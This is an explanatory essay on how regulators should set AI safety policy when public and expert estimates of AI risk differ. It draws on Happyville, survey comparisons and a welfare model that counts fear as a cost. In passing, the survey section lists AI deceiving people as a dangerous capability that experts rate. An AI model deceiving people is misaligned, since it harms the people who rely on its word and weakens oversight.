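# Regulating AI risk when the public and experts disagree about how large it is

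## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Risk regulation is the part of public policy that sets safety measures against hazards such as contaminated water, floods, car crashes and, in recent years, the misuse and failure of artificial intelligence (AI). Regulators mostly work from specialists' estimates of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, while citizens and firms act on their own beliefs. Salanié and Treich (2005) observe in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism* that, for environmental and health risks, these beliefs are often quite different from those of the best experts and vary from person to person. Economists have studied what a regulator should do about this difference since at least the 1980s.

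Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, presents the problem as a puzzle in which the reader is Director of Environmental Protection in a town of 1,000 adults. A naturally occurring substance has got into the drinking water. Every resident believes it may be behind the town's high cancer rate, and each would actually pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The world's top ten risk assessors, several of whom work for an activist group that campaigns against environmental cancer, find no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at doses much higher than the residents receive. They cannot prove it is harmless, but each would stake their professional reputation that it is. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all government officials and remain frightened. Portney asks whether the annual benefits of removing the substance are $1,000,000, zero,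 or some number in between. He then changes the story so that an industrial polluter put the substance there and faces a lawsuit, and asks whether a reader who answered $1,000,000 would also support damages of $1,000,000 a year. He answers neither question and invites readers to send in their own answers.

The puzzle is awkward for economists because they generally measure benefits by willingness to pay. By that measure the treatment system is worth $1,000,000 a year to the town, though according to the assessors' findings it would prevent no cancers. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2020), in *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks*, found something close to Happyville when they surveyed the public about a chemical from plastic bottles, a herbicide and traces of prescription drugs in water. Respondents offered inordinately high sums to reduce these risks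 even when they were unsure whether the risks reached them, and Viscusi and his co-authors doubt that such sums reliably measure the actual benefits. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, model the director's choice formally.

People also underestimate risks. *Public protection against misperceived risks* (Pauly, Kunreuther and Vaupel, 1984) starts from householders who underestimate the chance of a flood and drivers who underestimate how much a passive restraint, such as an airbag, would protect them. In the paper's model, everyone faces the same risk and believes it is smaller than it is. A safety device costs less than the loss it would prevent on average, but much more than the loss people believe it would prevent, so nobody buys it. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 1 in 100, and a barrier that costs 5 would reduce the damage by 1,000. The barrier saves 10 on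 average, so it is worth buying, but a householder who puts the chance at 1 in 500 expects it to save only 2 and does not buy it.

Flood insurance in the United States looks like a case of this. The federal government began to subsidise it heavily in 1968, but by 1972 only 3,000 of 21,000 eligible communities had joined the programme. Federal relief may also have kept take-up low, since it already covered part of uninsured people's losses, and the two causes are hard to separate using the participation figure alone.

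It is uncertain whether the public more often underestimates or overestimates risks. Cross, in *The Subtle Vices Behind Environmental Values*, a law article that opposes letting public opinion steer risk regulation, remarks in a footnote that the public probably underestimates more risks than it overestimates. His only example is a study in which people underestimated the danger from germs in food, so the remark is little more than a reason to take underestimation seriously. A regulator needs a method that can handle both mistakes. Viscusi argues in *Rational Benefit Assessment for an Irrational World* that if agencies discourage products whose dangers consumers underestimate, they should also promote accurate beliefs where consumers overestimate a danger.

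### From drinking water to AI

Both mistakes have counterparts in AI. The AI version of Happyville would be a country whose citizens demand expensive checks for an ability that specialists have looked for in current models and not found. Portney's second question becomes whether a developer should owe damages to people who sincerely fear a model that specialists think harmless. A business makes the opposite mistake if it gives an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks such as sending messages, moving files or making payments) unrestricted access to its accounts because its managers think a serious error much less likely than specialists do. A regulator can face both mistakes at once, since the same citizen may overestimate one AI risk and underestimate another.

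The analogy is loose in one important respect. Portney's ten assessors agree "to a person", and their tests measure the thing in dispute. Surveys show that AI specialists disagree about the size of many risks, and for the gravest harms they have no record of past cases to count. The *expert estimate*, meaning the probability and size of harm as specialists judge it, is therefore a contested judgement for most AI risks, though it may still be the best figure a regulator has. *Perceived risk* is the probability and size of harm that a particular person or firm acts on.

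Portney also leaves something out that matters a great deal for AI. His residents have no bottled water and no filters at home; the town builds the treatment system or they go on drinking. With AI, many people can do something for themselves, at a cost. Such an effort is a *private precaution*, and four groups can take one:

- A developer, the company that trains a model, can spend additional weeks before release looking for ways in which the model could help a criminal.
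- A deployer, a company that builds someone else's model into its own product, can limit what the product may do. A bank might require an employee to approve every payment that an AI agent proposes above a set amount.
- A user can check a chatbot's advice about a medicine with a pharmacist before acting on it.
- An organisation open to attack, such as a hospital, can repair weak points in its software and keep copies of its records offline, whether or not it uses AI itself.

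These groups differ in how much they can do to reduce the risk. *Reforming Risk Regulation* (Noll, 1996) describes hazards that exposed people cannot detect without unreasonable effort and cannot reduce without expert help, so a warning label does little for them. Chatbot users are often in that position because nobody can inspect a model through a chat window, though large developers usually are not. A user may take no precaution because they are mistaken about the risk or because no useful precaution is available to them.

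A *public measure* is safety that the state provides or pays for and that protects everyone alike. Happyville's treatment system is one, since it would clean everyone's water, whether or not they are frightened. State testing of AI models is another. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, examines advanced models for dangerous abilities, and when a developer repairs a flaw the institute has found, every user of the model is safer. Public cyber defence would include a national agency that finds and shuts down servers criminals use for automated attacks, which also protects firms that never knew they were targets. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests against a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens, so that someone who has obtained instructions from an AI model cannot simply buy the material. This screening is a public measure if the state maintains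 the list and the software and gives both to every supplier, but a private precaution if one supplier builds a system for its own orders.

Part of the case for public measures is that any number of people can use a finding about a risk without using it up. Noll points out that it therefore makes sense for everyone exposed to a risk to share the cost of identifying it and working out a response. If a thousand deployers each tested the same model for the same flaw, they would mostly repeat one another's work.

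A law that orders developers to test their own models compels a private precaution, because the developer still does the work and bears the cost. The distinction between public and private precautions matters later because the state can raise safety through either, and people may respond differently to each.

### Notation

Four symbols are enough to state most of the problem.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
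|---|---|---|
| x | Private precaution | Weeks that a developer spends testing a model before release |
| g | Public measure | Tests that a state institute runs on the same model |
| H(x, g) | Expected harm on the expert estimate, given x and g | The harm from misuse that remains after both kinds of testing |
| λ (lambda) | Perception factor: perceived harm divided by the expert estimate | 0.5 for a developer who thinks the harm half as large as specialists do |

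*Expected harm* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If specialists see a 2 per cent chance of a loss of 5,000, the expected harm is 100. All such numbers here are illustrations in arbitrary units, not estimates of AI risk. Expected harm, H(x, g), falls as x or g rises. *Public provision* is the amount of g that the state supplies. A person with perception factor λ acts as if the expected harm were λH(x, g), so λ below 1 means underestimation and λ above 1 means overestimation. In Happyville, λ would be the residents' estimate divided by the assessors' estimate, but this ratio breaks down because the assessors' estimate is close to zero. If the assessors had put the harm at $1 per resident a year and the residents had put it at $1,000, λ would be 1,000.

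Much of the analysis depends on the word *marginal*, which means "of the next unit". Suppose that a developer who does no testing leaves an expected harm of 100 units. One week of testing reduces it to 60, a second week to 40 and a third to 30. The marginal benefit of the first week is 40, of the second 20 and of the third 10. If each week costs 15, the third is not worth doing, even though the three weeks together prevent 70 units of harm at a cost of 45. Deciding how much testing to do therefore requires comparing the benefit of the next week with its cost, not just showing that testing is worthwhile overall.

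The marginal benefit of a private precaution can also depend on what the state does, which is why x and g are in one function. If a state institute has already found the obvious flaws, the developer's first week may remove much less than 40. Other public measures raise the marginal benefit of private precautions. For example, a prompt official alert about a weak point in hospital software makes an hour of repair work at the hospital more valuable.

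A single λ is a simplification. It assumes that a person who believes the harm is half its actual size also believes every precaution is half as beneficial as it is. Pauly and colleagues allow for a different mistake, in which people judge the probability of an accident correctly but underestimate how much a safety device would reduce the loss. A fatalist about AI, who thinks the danger is enormous and every precaution useless, would be an example. Asked about the danger, this person would appear to have a λ well above 1, but would behave like someone with a λ near zero, because choices about precaution depend on what people believe the next unit of precaution would achieve.

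The factor also measures the size of a gap but not its cause. Cross distrusts public opinion, but he accepts that ignorance does not fully explain why lay people and scientists rate risks differently. People also care whether a risk is voluntary and how much dread it arouses, so a λ of 3 could reflect a factual error, a difference in values or both. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, builds a framework in which well-being depends on both the objective and the perceived risk, partly because the fear that comes with the belief is unpleasant. H as defined here covers only the harm that specialists expect, so anyone who wants to count the residents' fear has to add it separately.

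### Externality and internality

People can take too little precaution for two different reasons. An *externality* is harm that falls on people other than the one who chooses the precaution. Suppose a developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to cancel operations. The patients had no dealings with the developer, and the developer doesn't bear their losses. An *internality* is harm that people do to themselves because they misjudge a risk. The business that gave an AI agent free access to its accounts is an example if the agent destroys only the business's own records and the owners bear the whole loss.

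The two cases call for different remedies. The developer may know the expert estimate, believe it completely and still do too little, since others bear most of the damage. More information will not change that, but a corrective tax or a duty to compensate victims might, because either would make the developer take other people's losses into account. The owners of the business already bear their loss in full, so a duty to compensate would do nothing. They lack an accurate belief about the risk, and information is the direct remedy. Where information fails to persuade them, a government can consider what Johansson-Stenman calls "internality-correcting" taxation; his example is a tax on fatty food. Protecting business owners from their own choices is also harder to justify than protecting patients from a careless developer, because it requires a claim to know the owners' interests better than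 they do. The justification therefore depends heavily on the quality of the expert estimate. A Cato Institute article on safety regulation accepts both poor risk information and externalities as possible grounds for government action, although the institute is generally sceptical of state intervention.

In practice the two often occur together. Suppose a developer's model carries an expected harm of 100, of which 30 would fall on the developer and 70 on other people. If the developer's λ is 0.5 and it gives no weight to other people's losses, it acts as if the harm were 15, half of its own 30. Accurate information would raise that figure to 30. Making the developer liable for all the damage, without changing its beliefs, would raise it to 50, half of the full 100, assuming the developer could pay. Raising it to 100 requires both remedies.

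A precaution can protect both the person who takes it and others. In *Public and private incentives for self-protection*, Treich and Salanié give the example of wearing a mask in an epidemic, which lowers the wearer's risk of infection and the risk that the wearer infects someone else. They add that people who feel protected may go out more often, which raises the risk for all. Securing a hospital's network has similar effects. An intruder who fails to break in cannot use the hospital's systems to reach the clinics connected to it, but staff who feel secure may connect more of the hospital's equipment.

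### The regulator's decisions

A regulator who knows that λ differs from 1 must first decide whether to judge success by the experts' estimate or the public's, and then faces four practical decisions.

One question is how much of the public measure to provide, and in particular whether to provide more of it because people underestimate the risk. Another is how to allow for *crowding out*, the fall in private precaution that a public measure or a legal requirement causes. If a state adds ten units of testing, developers may drop four of their own.

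The regulator must also decide how strict to make a *uniform rule*, one requirement for all developers, when developers differ in the risk they create, their safety costs and their λ. The same testing period may be far too short for one company and a waste of money for another.

The last decision arises when taxes and subsidies are unavailable. A tax can in principle make each developer pay for the full harm its choices cause, but a legislature may refuse to pass one, or the harm may be too hard to measure to set the rate. The regulator then needs a *second-best policy*, the best one available without the instrument that would fix the problem directly. It may have to use public testing or a uniform rule as a partial substitute for the tax.

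## What the public and experts believe about AI risk

None of the main surveys on AI risk measures λ directly. To do that, researchers would need to ask experts and the public how much harm they expect from the same hazard over the same period. They have usually asked simpler questions, such as how probable a harm is, how severe it would be, how exposed the respondent is personally, or how fast AI will improve. Many polls ask only whether AI will be good or bad on balance, and the answer depends on the benefits people expect as well as the harms.

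Someone can estimate one of these quantities higher than the experts do and another lower. In the earlier example, specialists see a 2 per cent chance of a loss of 5,000. A citizen who sees a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 10,000 arrives at the same expected harm, 100, so their λ is 1. A researcher who asked only about probability would conclude that the citizen underestimates the risk by half, and one who asked only about severity would conclude that the citizen overestimates it by a factor of two.

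### The probability of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of public and expert views. It draws on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey in which the institute asks the same questions of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people whose past forecasts have been unusually accurate). In May and June 2026 the institute asked for the chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, while the public's figure was 35 per cent.

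The ratio of 35 to 62, about 0.56, understates the gap because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the harm grows with each event. If the events are independent, a probability p of at least one implies an expected number of −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. That comes to 0.43 events by 2050 for the public and 0.97 for the experts, a ratio of roughly 0.45. If both groups also expected the same damage per event, λ for this class of harm would be a little under a half.

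The best evidence that the public underestimates AI risk rests on one question, and older surveys suggested the opposite. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, ranging from loss of privacy to the collapse of civilisation. The voters rated both higher than the experts did.

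In Germany, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) got a more mixed result in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public, each of whom rated 15 of 71 short scenarios. Respondents marked how likely each development was within ten years on a six-point scale, which the team converted to run from −100 to +100. The experts averaged 25.2 and the public 12.7. These are positions on a scale, not probabilities, and the scenarios included welcome and harmless developments, such as AI becoming humorous, as well as dangerous ones. The lower average therefore shows that the public expects less to happen, not that it expects less harm. The individual scenarios are more useful here, and the table compares some of them with the other two studies.

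| Harm | How likely the public thinks it, compared with experts | Study |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 | Less likely | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI favours certain groups of people | Less likely | Brauner and colleagues |
| Misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons | More likely | Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
| Humans can no longer control AI | More likely | Brauner and colleagues |
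| AI destroys humanity or brings down civilisation | More likely | Brauner and colleagues; Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
| AI makes people lonely | More likely | Brauner and colleagues |

As far as separate studies can show a pattern, the public rates the risk of the most dramatic harms higher than experts do, and the risk of bias and of large but survivable accidents lower. Loneliness is an exception. The experts and superforecasters in LEAP most often expected a major harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The public and experts disagree less about which outcomes are more likely than others. Across the 71 German scenarios, the public's likelihood ratings correlated at 0.73 with the experts', and the American voters and experts agreed that existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do more damage.

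It isn't clear why the 2024 and 2026 results point in opposite directions. The two studies surveyed different kinds of experts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers who had published at the three leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 120 agreed to take part, while LEAP's experts also include economists and policy researchers. LEAP's public sample is also unusual. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes it as around 1,400 "especially engaged" members of the public. One team asked for ratings and the other for probabilities, and an event that kills 50 people is far less severe than the collapse of civilisation. Experts may also have become more worried between 2024 and 2026.

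A gap between public and expert views of AI risk does not show which side is mistaken, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues left that question open. They thought that voters might be reacting to emotive subjects such as terrorism, but also that AI researchers might have reasons to play down risks that their own work contributes to.

People can also overlook a risk entirely. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 people in the United States scenarios about a fictional chatbot, based on publicly reported incidents. In one, a user asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Most participants knew about failures that appear in a chatbot's output, such as made-up facts, but many were unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as a developer's careless collection or use of data. The results can't be used to calculate λ,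 because the study's eight specialists checked which failure each scenario illustrated and didn't estimate how often it happens. But λ is effectively zero for a precaution against a hazard that someone has never thought of.

### Severity and personal exposure

There is much less evidence on severity. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked voters and experts about likelihood and impact separately, and the two groups differed more on impact (a coefficient of 0.65 in their statistical model) than on likelihood (0.31). If the public still expects more damage from each event than experts do, this would offset some of the effect of its lower probability estimates. To bring a λ of 0.45 to 1, the public would have to expect about 2.2 times as much damage per event as experts do. The 2024 coefficients come from ratings and can't be converted into such a multiple, so λ for major harm events could be well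 below 1 or close to it.

Perceived personal risk matters most for private precautions, because people protect themselves according to what they think could happen to them. In the German survey, the public rated its own risk from AI at 34.7 on the same −100 to +100 scale, and the experts rated theirs at 19.3. Each respondent was rating their own risk, so the gap does not by itself show that the public overestimates. A professor of machine learning may be less likely than a translator to lose work to AI, and they could both be right about themselves. Testing for overestimation would require asking the experts to estimate the translator's risk.

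In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate how vulnerable different groups are to 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts rated both AI users and members of the public who are affected by AI without using it as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of these risks. Experts therefore appear to agree with the public that ordinary people are more at risk from AI than experts are.

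People may still miss particular dangers to themselves. Li and colleagues cite research by Oppenlaender and co-authors on text-to-image systems, in which most participants knew about risks to society, such as lost jobs, but were "oblivious" to personal ones, such as legal trouble over copyright. The German answers suggest that respondents find the two kinds of risk hard to separate. Brauner and colleagues also asked about risk to society as a whole, but left those answers out of the analysis because they followed the answers about personal risk so closely.

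### The pace of AI progress

The public's forecasts are most consistently lower than the experts' on the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP forecasts from April and May 2026 of when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

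The groups nearly agreed in their shorter-term forecasts. The institute told them that the longest tasks models could then do at that success rate took a person 1.5 hours, and asked what the figure would be at the end of 2026. The public said 3 hours, the experts 3.4 and the superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, which runs the test, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for December and only about 20 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left. The experts' forecast of 2030 may therefore be too late as well, in which case comparing the public with the experts understates how much the public underestimates the pace of progress.

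The gap has also been growing. LEAP uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's forecast rose from 7.18 to 7.25. In earlier LEAP forecasts for 2030, listed by Wladawsky-Berger, experts expected people to use AI in 18 per cent of working hours and driverless cars to make 20 per cent of ride-hailing trips, while the public expected 10 and 12 per cent. The public sometimes expects faster change than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, the public expected companies worth $10 billion with five or fewer staff by 2031, a year earlier than experts did.

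People's beliefs about how fast AI will progress affect how much harm they expect from it. LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050, defined as the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive within five years. The median answer was 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant to human workers, and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. A hypothetical expert who accepts these figures and gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and slow progress a 60 per cent chance would put the overall risk at 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1, or 2.6 per cent. A citizen who accepts the same figures but gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance and slow progress a 90 per cent chance would put it at 1.4 per cent. Their λ is 1.4 / 2.6, or about 0.54, even though they agree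 about how dangerous each kind of AI would be.

### Pessimism about AI overall

The public expects less from AI than experts do and is also less optimistic about its overall effect. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, 42 per cent of the public thought that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters. Among experts, 72.7 per cent thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6 per cent of the public. Similar shares of experts (68.4 per cent) and the public (66.7 per cent) expected people to become worse at forming personal relationships.

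Other surveys also find that the public is more negative about AI than experts are. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, during 2025. They found that 83 per cent of the public and 46 per cent of the practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative. Asked about the longer term, 77 per cent of the public and 51 per cent of the practitioners expected a negative effect. The exact percentages don't mean much, because Loakman and Lin found respondents through email lists, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and 30 per cent of the public sample worked in technology. But the results fit with a larger comparison that the Pew Research Center published in 2025, based on more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI. Loakman and Lin report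 that the experts in that study were considerably more optimistic than the public, particularly about medical care, education and the economy.

Much of the difference between the public and experts lies in the benefits they expect, so it doesn't show that the public overestimates AI risk. In the German survey, experts rated the usefulness of the scenarios at 15.3 on average, while the public rated it at −5.2. Perceived benefits also influenced the experts' overall verdicts about three times as strongly as perceived risks did, but the public's only about twice as strongly. Two people could therefore agree on the size of every risk and still disagree about whether AI is a good thing. In LEAP, the public sample was more pessimistic than the experts about AI as a whole, despite thinking a major harm event much less likely.

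### How far the experts disagree

The size of λ also depends on which experts supply the estimate. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, each expert spread 100 points across five levels of severity for each risk they knew about. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

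Assuming that governments and companies did nothing new, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10 per cent of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The average was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Both averages fell to 12 per cent when the panel assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, but the average for each of the 24 risks was still at least 5 per cent.

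LEAP's experts were much less alarmed. They thought that a major harm event, if one happens, has a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying that by their 62 per cent probability of such an event gives about 16 per cent by 2031. That estimate covers all AI risks together and has a threshold of only 50 deaths, yet the Delphi panel put a higher probability on catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone.

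Part of the difference arises because the Delphi figures are means and the LEAP figures are medians. If nine experts say 2 per cent and a tenth says 90 per cent, the median is 2 per cent and the mean is 10.8 per cent. This matters a great deal in the Delphi study, where experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. The Delphi definition also covers intangible harms, which the LEAP definition leaves out.

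The rest of the difference may be due to who answered the survey. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed it; others volunteered through a public form. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so some averages come from as few as 34 people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than others, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They note that earlier forecasting tournaments produced figures of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though one tournament defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths.

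Specialists and good general forecasters have disagreed about AI risk for several years. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe, experts in the field gave a 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and superforecasters gave 2.13 per cent. But by 2026 LEAP's superforecasters gave a higher chance of a major harm event than its experts did. The widest gap is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. A citizen who thinks it is 2 per cent has a λ of 0.1 by the worried group's estimate and about 17 by the sceptical group's.

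Those 22 people were an extreme case by design, but wide disagreement among experts is normal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyzed all the forecasts of the 339 experts in the panel's first surveys. They found that about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Deciding which of these experts a regulator should listen to is a separate problem from comparing their views with the public's.

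Question wording causes problems even for careful researchers. In its first surveys, LEAP asked what percentage of its panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, and its report treated the answers as the probability of each. But a forecaster who is certain that 60 per cent of the panel will choose "slow" is also certain that most of the panel will choose it, so reporting a 60 per cent probability understates the forecaster's confidence. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, LEAP's team corrected the text after critics pointed this out, but maintained that the main findings stood.

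Very small probabilities are even harder to measure in a survey. LEAP's median expert puts the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if progress is slow. Few people have practice distinguishing 0.08 per cent from 1 per cent, and people tend to write whole numbers when a form asks for percentages. A respondent who thinks the danger is tiny and writes "1" has given a figure more than 12 times the experts'. That gap is proportionally much larger than the one between the public's 35 per cent and the experts' 62 per cent. An estimate of λ for events this rare could depend more on the answer format than on what respondents believe.

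## Whose estimate a regulator should use

When the public and experts disagree about a risk, a safety measure can be worth its cost by one group's estimate but not by the other's. Suppose experts expect a harm of 100, citizens expect 40, and a measure costing 30 would halve the harm. The measure prevents 50 by the experts' estimate, which is more than it costs, but only 20 by the citizens'. Salanié and Treich call a regulator *paternalist* if it maximises citizens' welfare using its own estimate of the risk. Such a regulator adopts the measure if it accepts the experts' figure. A *populist* regulator also maximises citizens' welfare, but it uses the citizens' own estimate and so rejects the measure.

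When people underestimate a risk, a populist regulator protects them less than a paternalist one would. This may be easy to overlook because the best-known examples, such as Happyville, involve a frightened public. If the public thinks a major AI accident is much less likely than experts do, as the LEAP survey suggests, a populist regulator would spend less than a paternalist one on preventing it.

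### The case for expert estimates

People usually want a safety measure because of what they think it will do. A resident of Happyville who pays for clean water wants to avoid cancer, and the money doesn't buy that if the substance in the water doesn't cause cancer. *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* therefore assumes that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, and accepts that this is sometimes paternalistic.

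Following public beliefs can also divert money from reducing larger dangers. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes a late-1980s project in which the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's ranking of environmental health risks with its own experts' ranking. The public's main concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts rated as a high risk. The experts did rate indoor radon and indoor air pollution as high risks, but the public ranked both at the bottom. The agency found that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's ranking.

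Sunstein's article reviews work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, whose studies suggest that many of these differences are factual mistakes. When Slovic asked people how many Americans die from various causes, they overestimated deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from quieter ones, such as asthma and diabetes. A likely explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. Few people would defend their guess about tornado deaths as an expression of their values, so a regulator that corrects it doesn't seem to override anything they care about.

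### The case for public beliefs

Populists first reply with an appeal to democratic authority. Joe Biden, then a senator, made this argument in 1994 at Stephen Breyer's Supreme Court confirmation hearing. Breyer had proposed a body of specialists who would move public money from small risks to large ones. Biden said Americans know that coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors do but still fear reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to suppose that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values.

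Sunstein's article describes parents in New York who changed their minds about removing asbestos from schools. They had demanded its removal, although experts thought the risk was small, but turned against it when they learned that the work would close the schools for weeks. This supports the paternalist only in part, because the parents had learned about a drawback of removal, not about the danger of asbestos. They may still have thought the risk was just as large and decided to live with it.

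A related argument concerns people's right to make their own choices. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* quotes Dudley and Mannix, who point out that governments do not change election results because of a theory that voters are biased. They argue that economic analysis should likewise record what consumers think a product is worth, not what a regulator believes they should think. A paternalist can answer that an election decides who governs and for what purposes, not how often AI agents make mistakes. The legislature can still overrule a regulator that relies on experts. The argument from consumer choice is also much weaker for externalities, since the victims never chose the product.

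Experts also have their own interests. Slovic found that toxicologists who worked for industry were far more optimistic about chemical risks than those who worked for governments or universities. Among British toxicologists, women rated risks as more serious than men did, so even people with similar training can judge the same hazards differently. Sunstein accepts that an employer's interests can bias experts, but replies that toxicologists differ much less from one another than from the public. His reply is good for chemicals but poor for AI, because the estimates of worried and sceptical AI specialists can differ more than a hundredfold. Many AI specialists also work for developers, while others depend on grants that donors give because they are worried about AI.

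Officials may be no better than experts at judging risk. Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, argue that regulators have the same psychological biases as everyone else, face pressure from interest groups, and don't personally bear the consequences of mistakes they make on other people's behalf. They cite a count finding that 95.5 per cent of behavioural economics articles recommending paternalist policies didn't analyse policymakers' own cognitive ability. This is a serious objection to trusting a regulator's judgement, but it doesn't favour populism, because Viscusi and Gayer also expect voters to carry their misperceptions into policy through elections and public pressure. Their argument mostly supports letting people make their own decisions about risks to themselves.

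### Values that a probability leaves out

The populist argument most relevant to using expert estimates is that the public and experts may be answering different questions. Slovic found that, besides the expected number of deaths, people care whether a risk is dreaded, new, uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic, whether they agreed to it, whether it falls unfairly on some groups, and whether future generations will face it. He calls this a "rival rationality" that experts should respect. The idea has influenced policy. When the Environmental Protection Agency analysed the benefits of removing arsenic from drinking water, one of its calculations raised the value of the risk by 7 per cent because exposure was involuntary and uncontrollable.

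Sunstein doubts that these values explain most of the disagreement. Slovic's team supplied the list of qualities and asked people to rate each hazard on it, so people who already thought a hazard was deadly may have rated it badly on every quality. Values alone also don't easily explain why respondents ranked smoking ninth out of 90 hazards and marijuana 85th, since people choose to use both. "Dread" may be little more than another word for fear. And a risk can be more or less voluntary, depending on whether people know about it and how hard it would be for them to avoid it.

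But Sunstein concedes that experts who count only lives are "genuinely obtuse", and that it is reasonable to give extra weight to dangers that are hard to avoid, cause special suffering or mainly threaten children. He wants policy to include people's values when they still hold them after reflection. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the gap between the public and experts is error, which researchers could investigate. Sunstein suggests asking people how many deaths they expect from each hazard. If their answers match the experts' and they still rank the hazards differently, the difference probably comes from their values.

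A regulator could split λ into two parts by asking citizens how much harm they expect. Suppose λ is 3, so citizens treat a risk as three times as serious as specialists do, but they expect only twice as much harm. The remaining factor of 1.5 may reflect that nobody asked for their consent. The regulator could then correct the factual error and keep the value judgment by multiplying the expert estimate by 1.5 rather than by 1 or 3. This compromise seems better than ignoring the public's weighting or adopting all of it, though it relies on people being able to report the two parts separately. It could matter a lot for AI, since many of the people whom experts consider vulnerable don't use it and never agreed to bear its risks.

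### Fear as a cost

Even a regulator who is sure that the public is wrong has a reason to care about what it believes, because fear is a cost whether or not there is anything to be afraid of. A simple version of Johansson-Stenman's framework, in the notation introduced earlier, is

W = −H − aλH − C

where W is welfare, a is the distress caused by each unit of perceived harm (λH), and C is the cost of safety measures. A measure can then do good by reducing the harm, the fear or both.

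Suppose H is 100, λ is 3 and a is 0.2. Perceived harm is then 300, and the loss from fear is 60. The table compares three measures that each cost 25.

| Measure | Fall in expected harm | Fall in perceived harm | Value of the reduced fear | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repair to an AI model that the public hears about | 20 | 60 | 12 | 7 |
| The same repair, which nobody notices | 20 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
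| A safety badge that changes nothing in the model | 0 | 150 | 30 | 5 |

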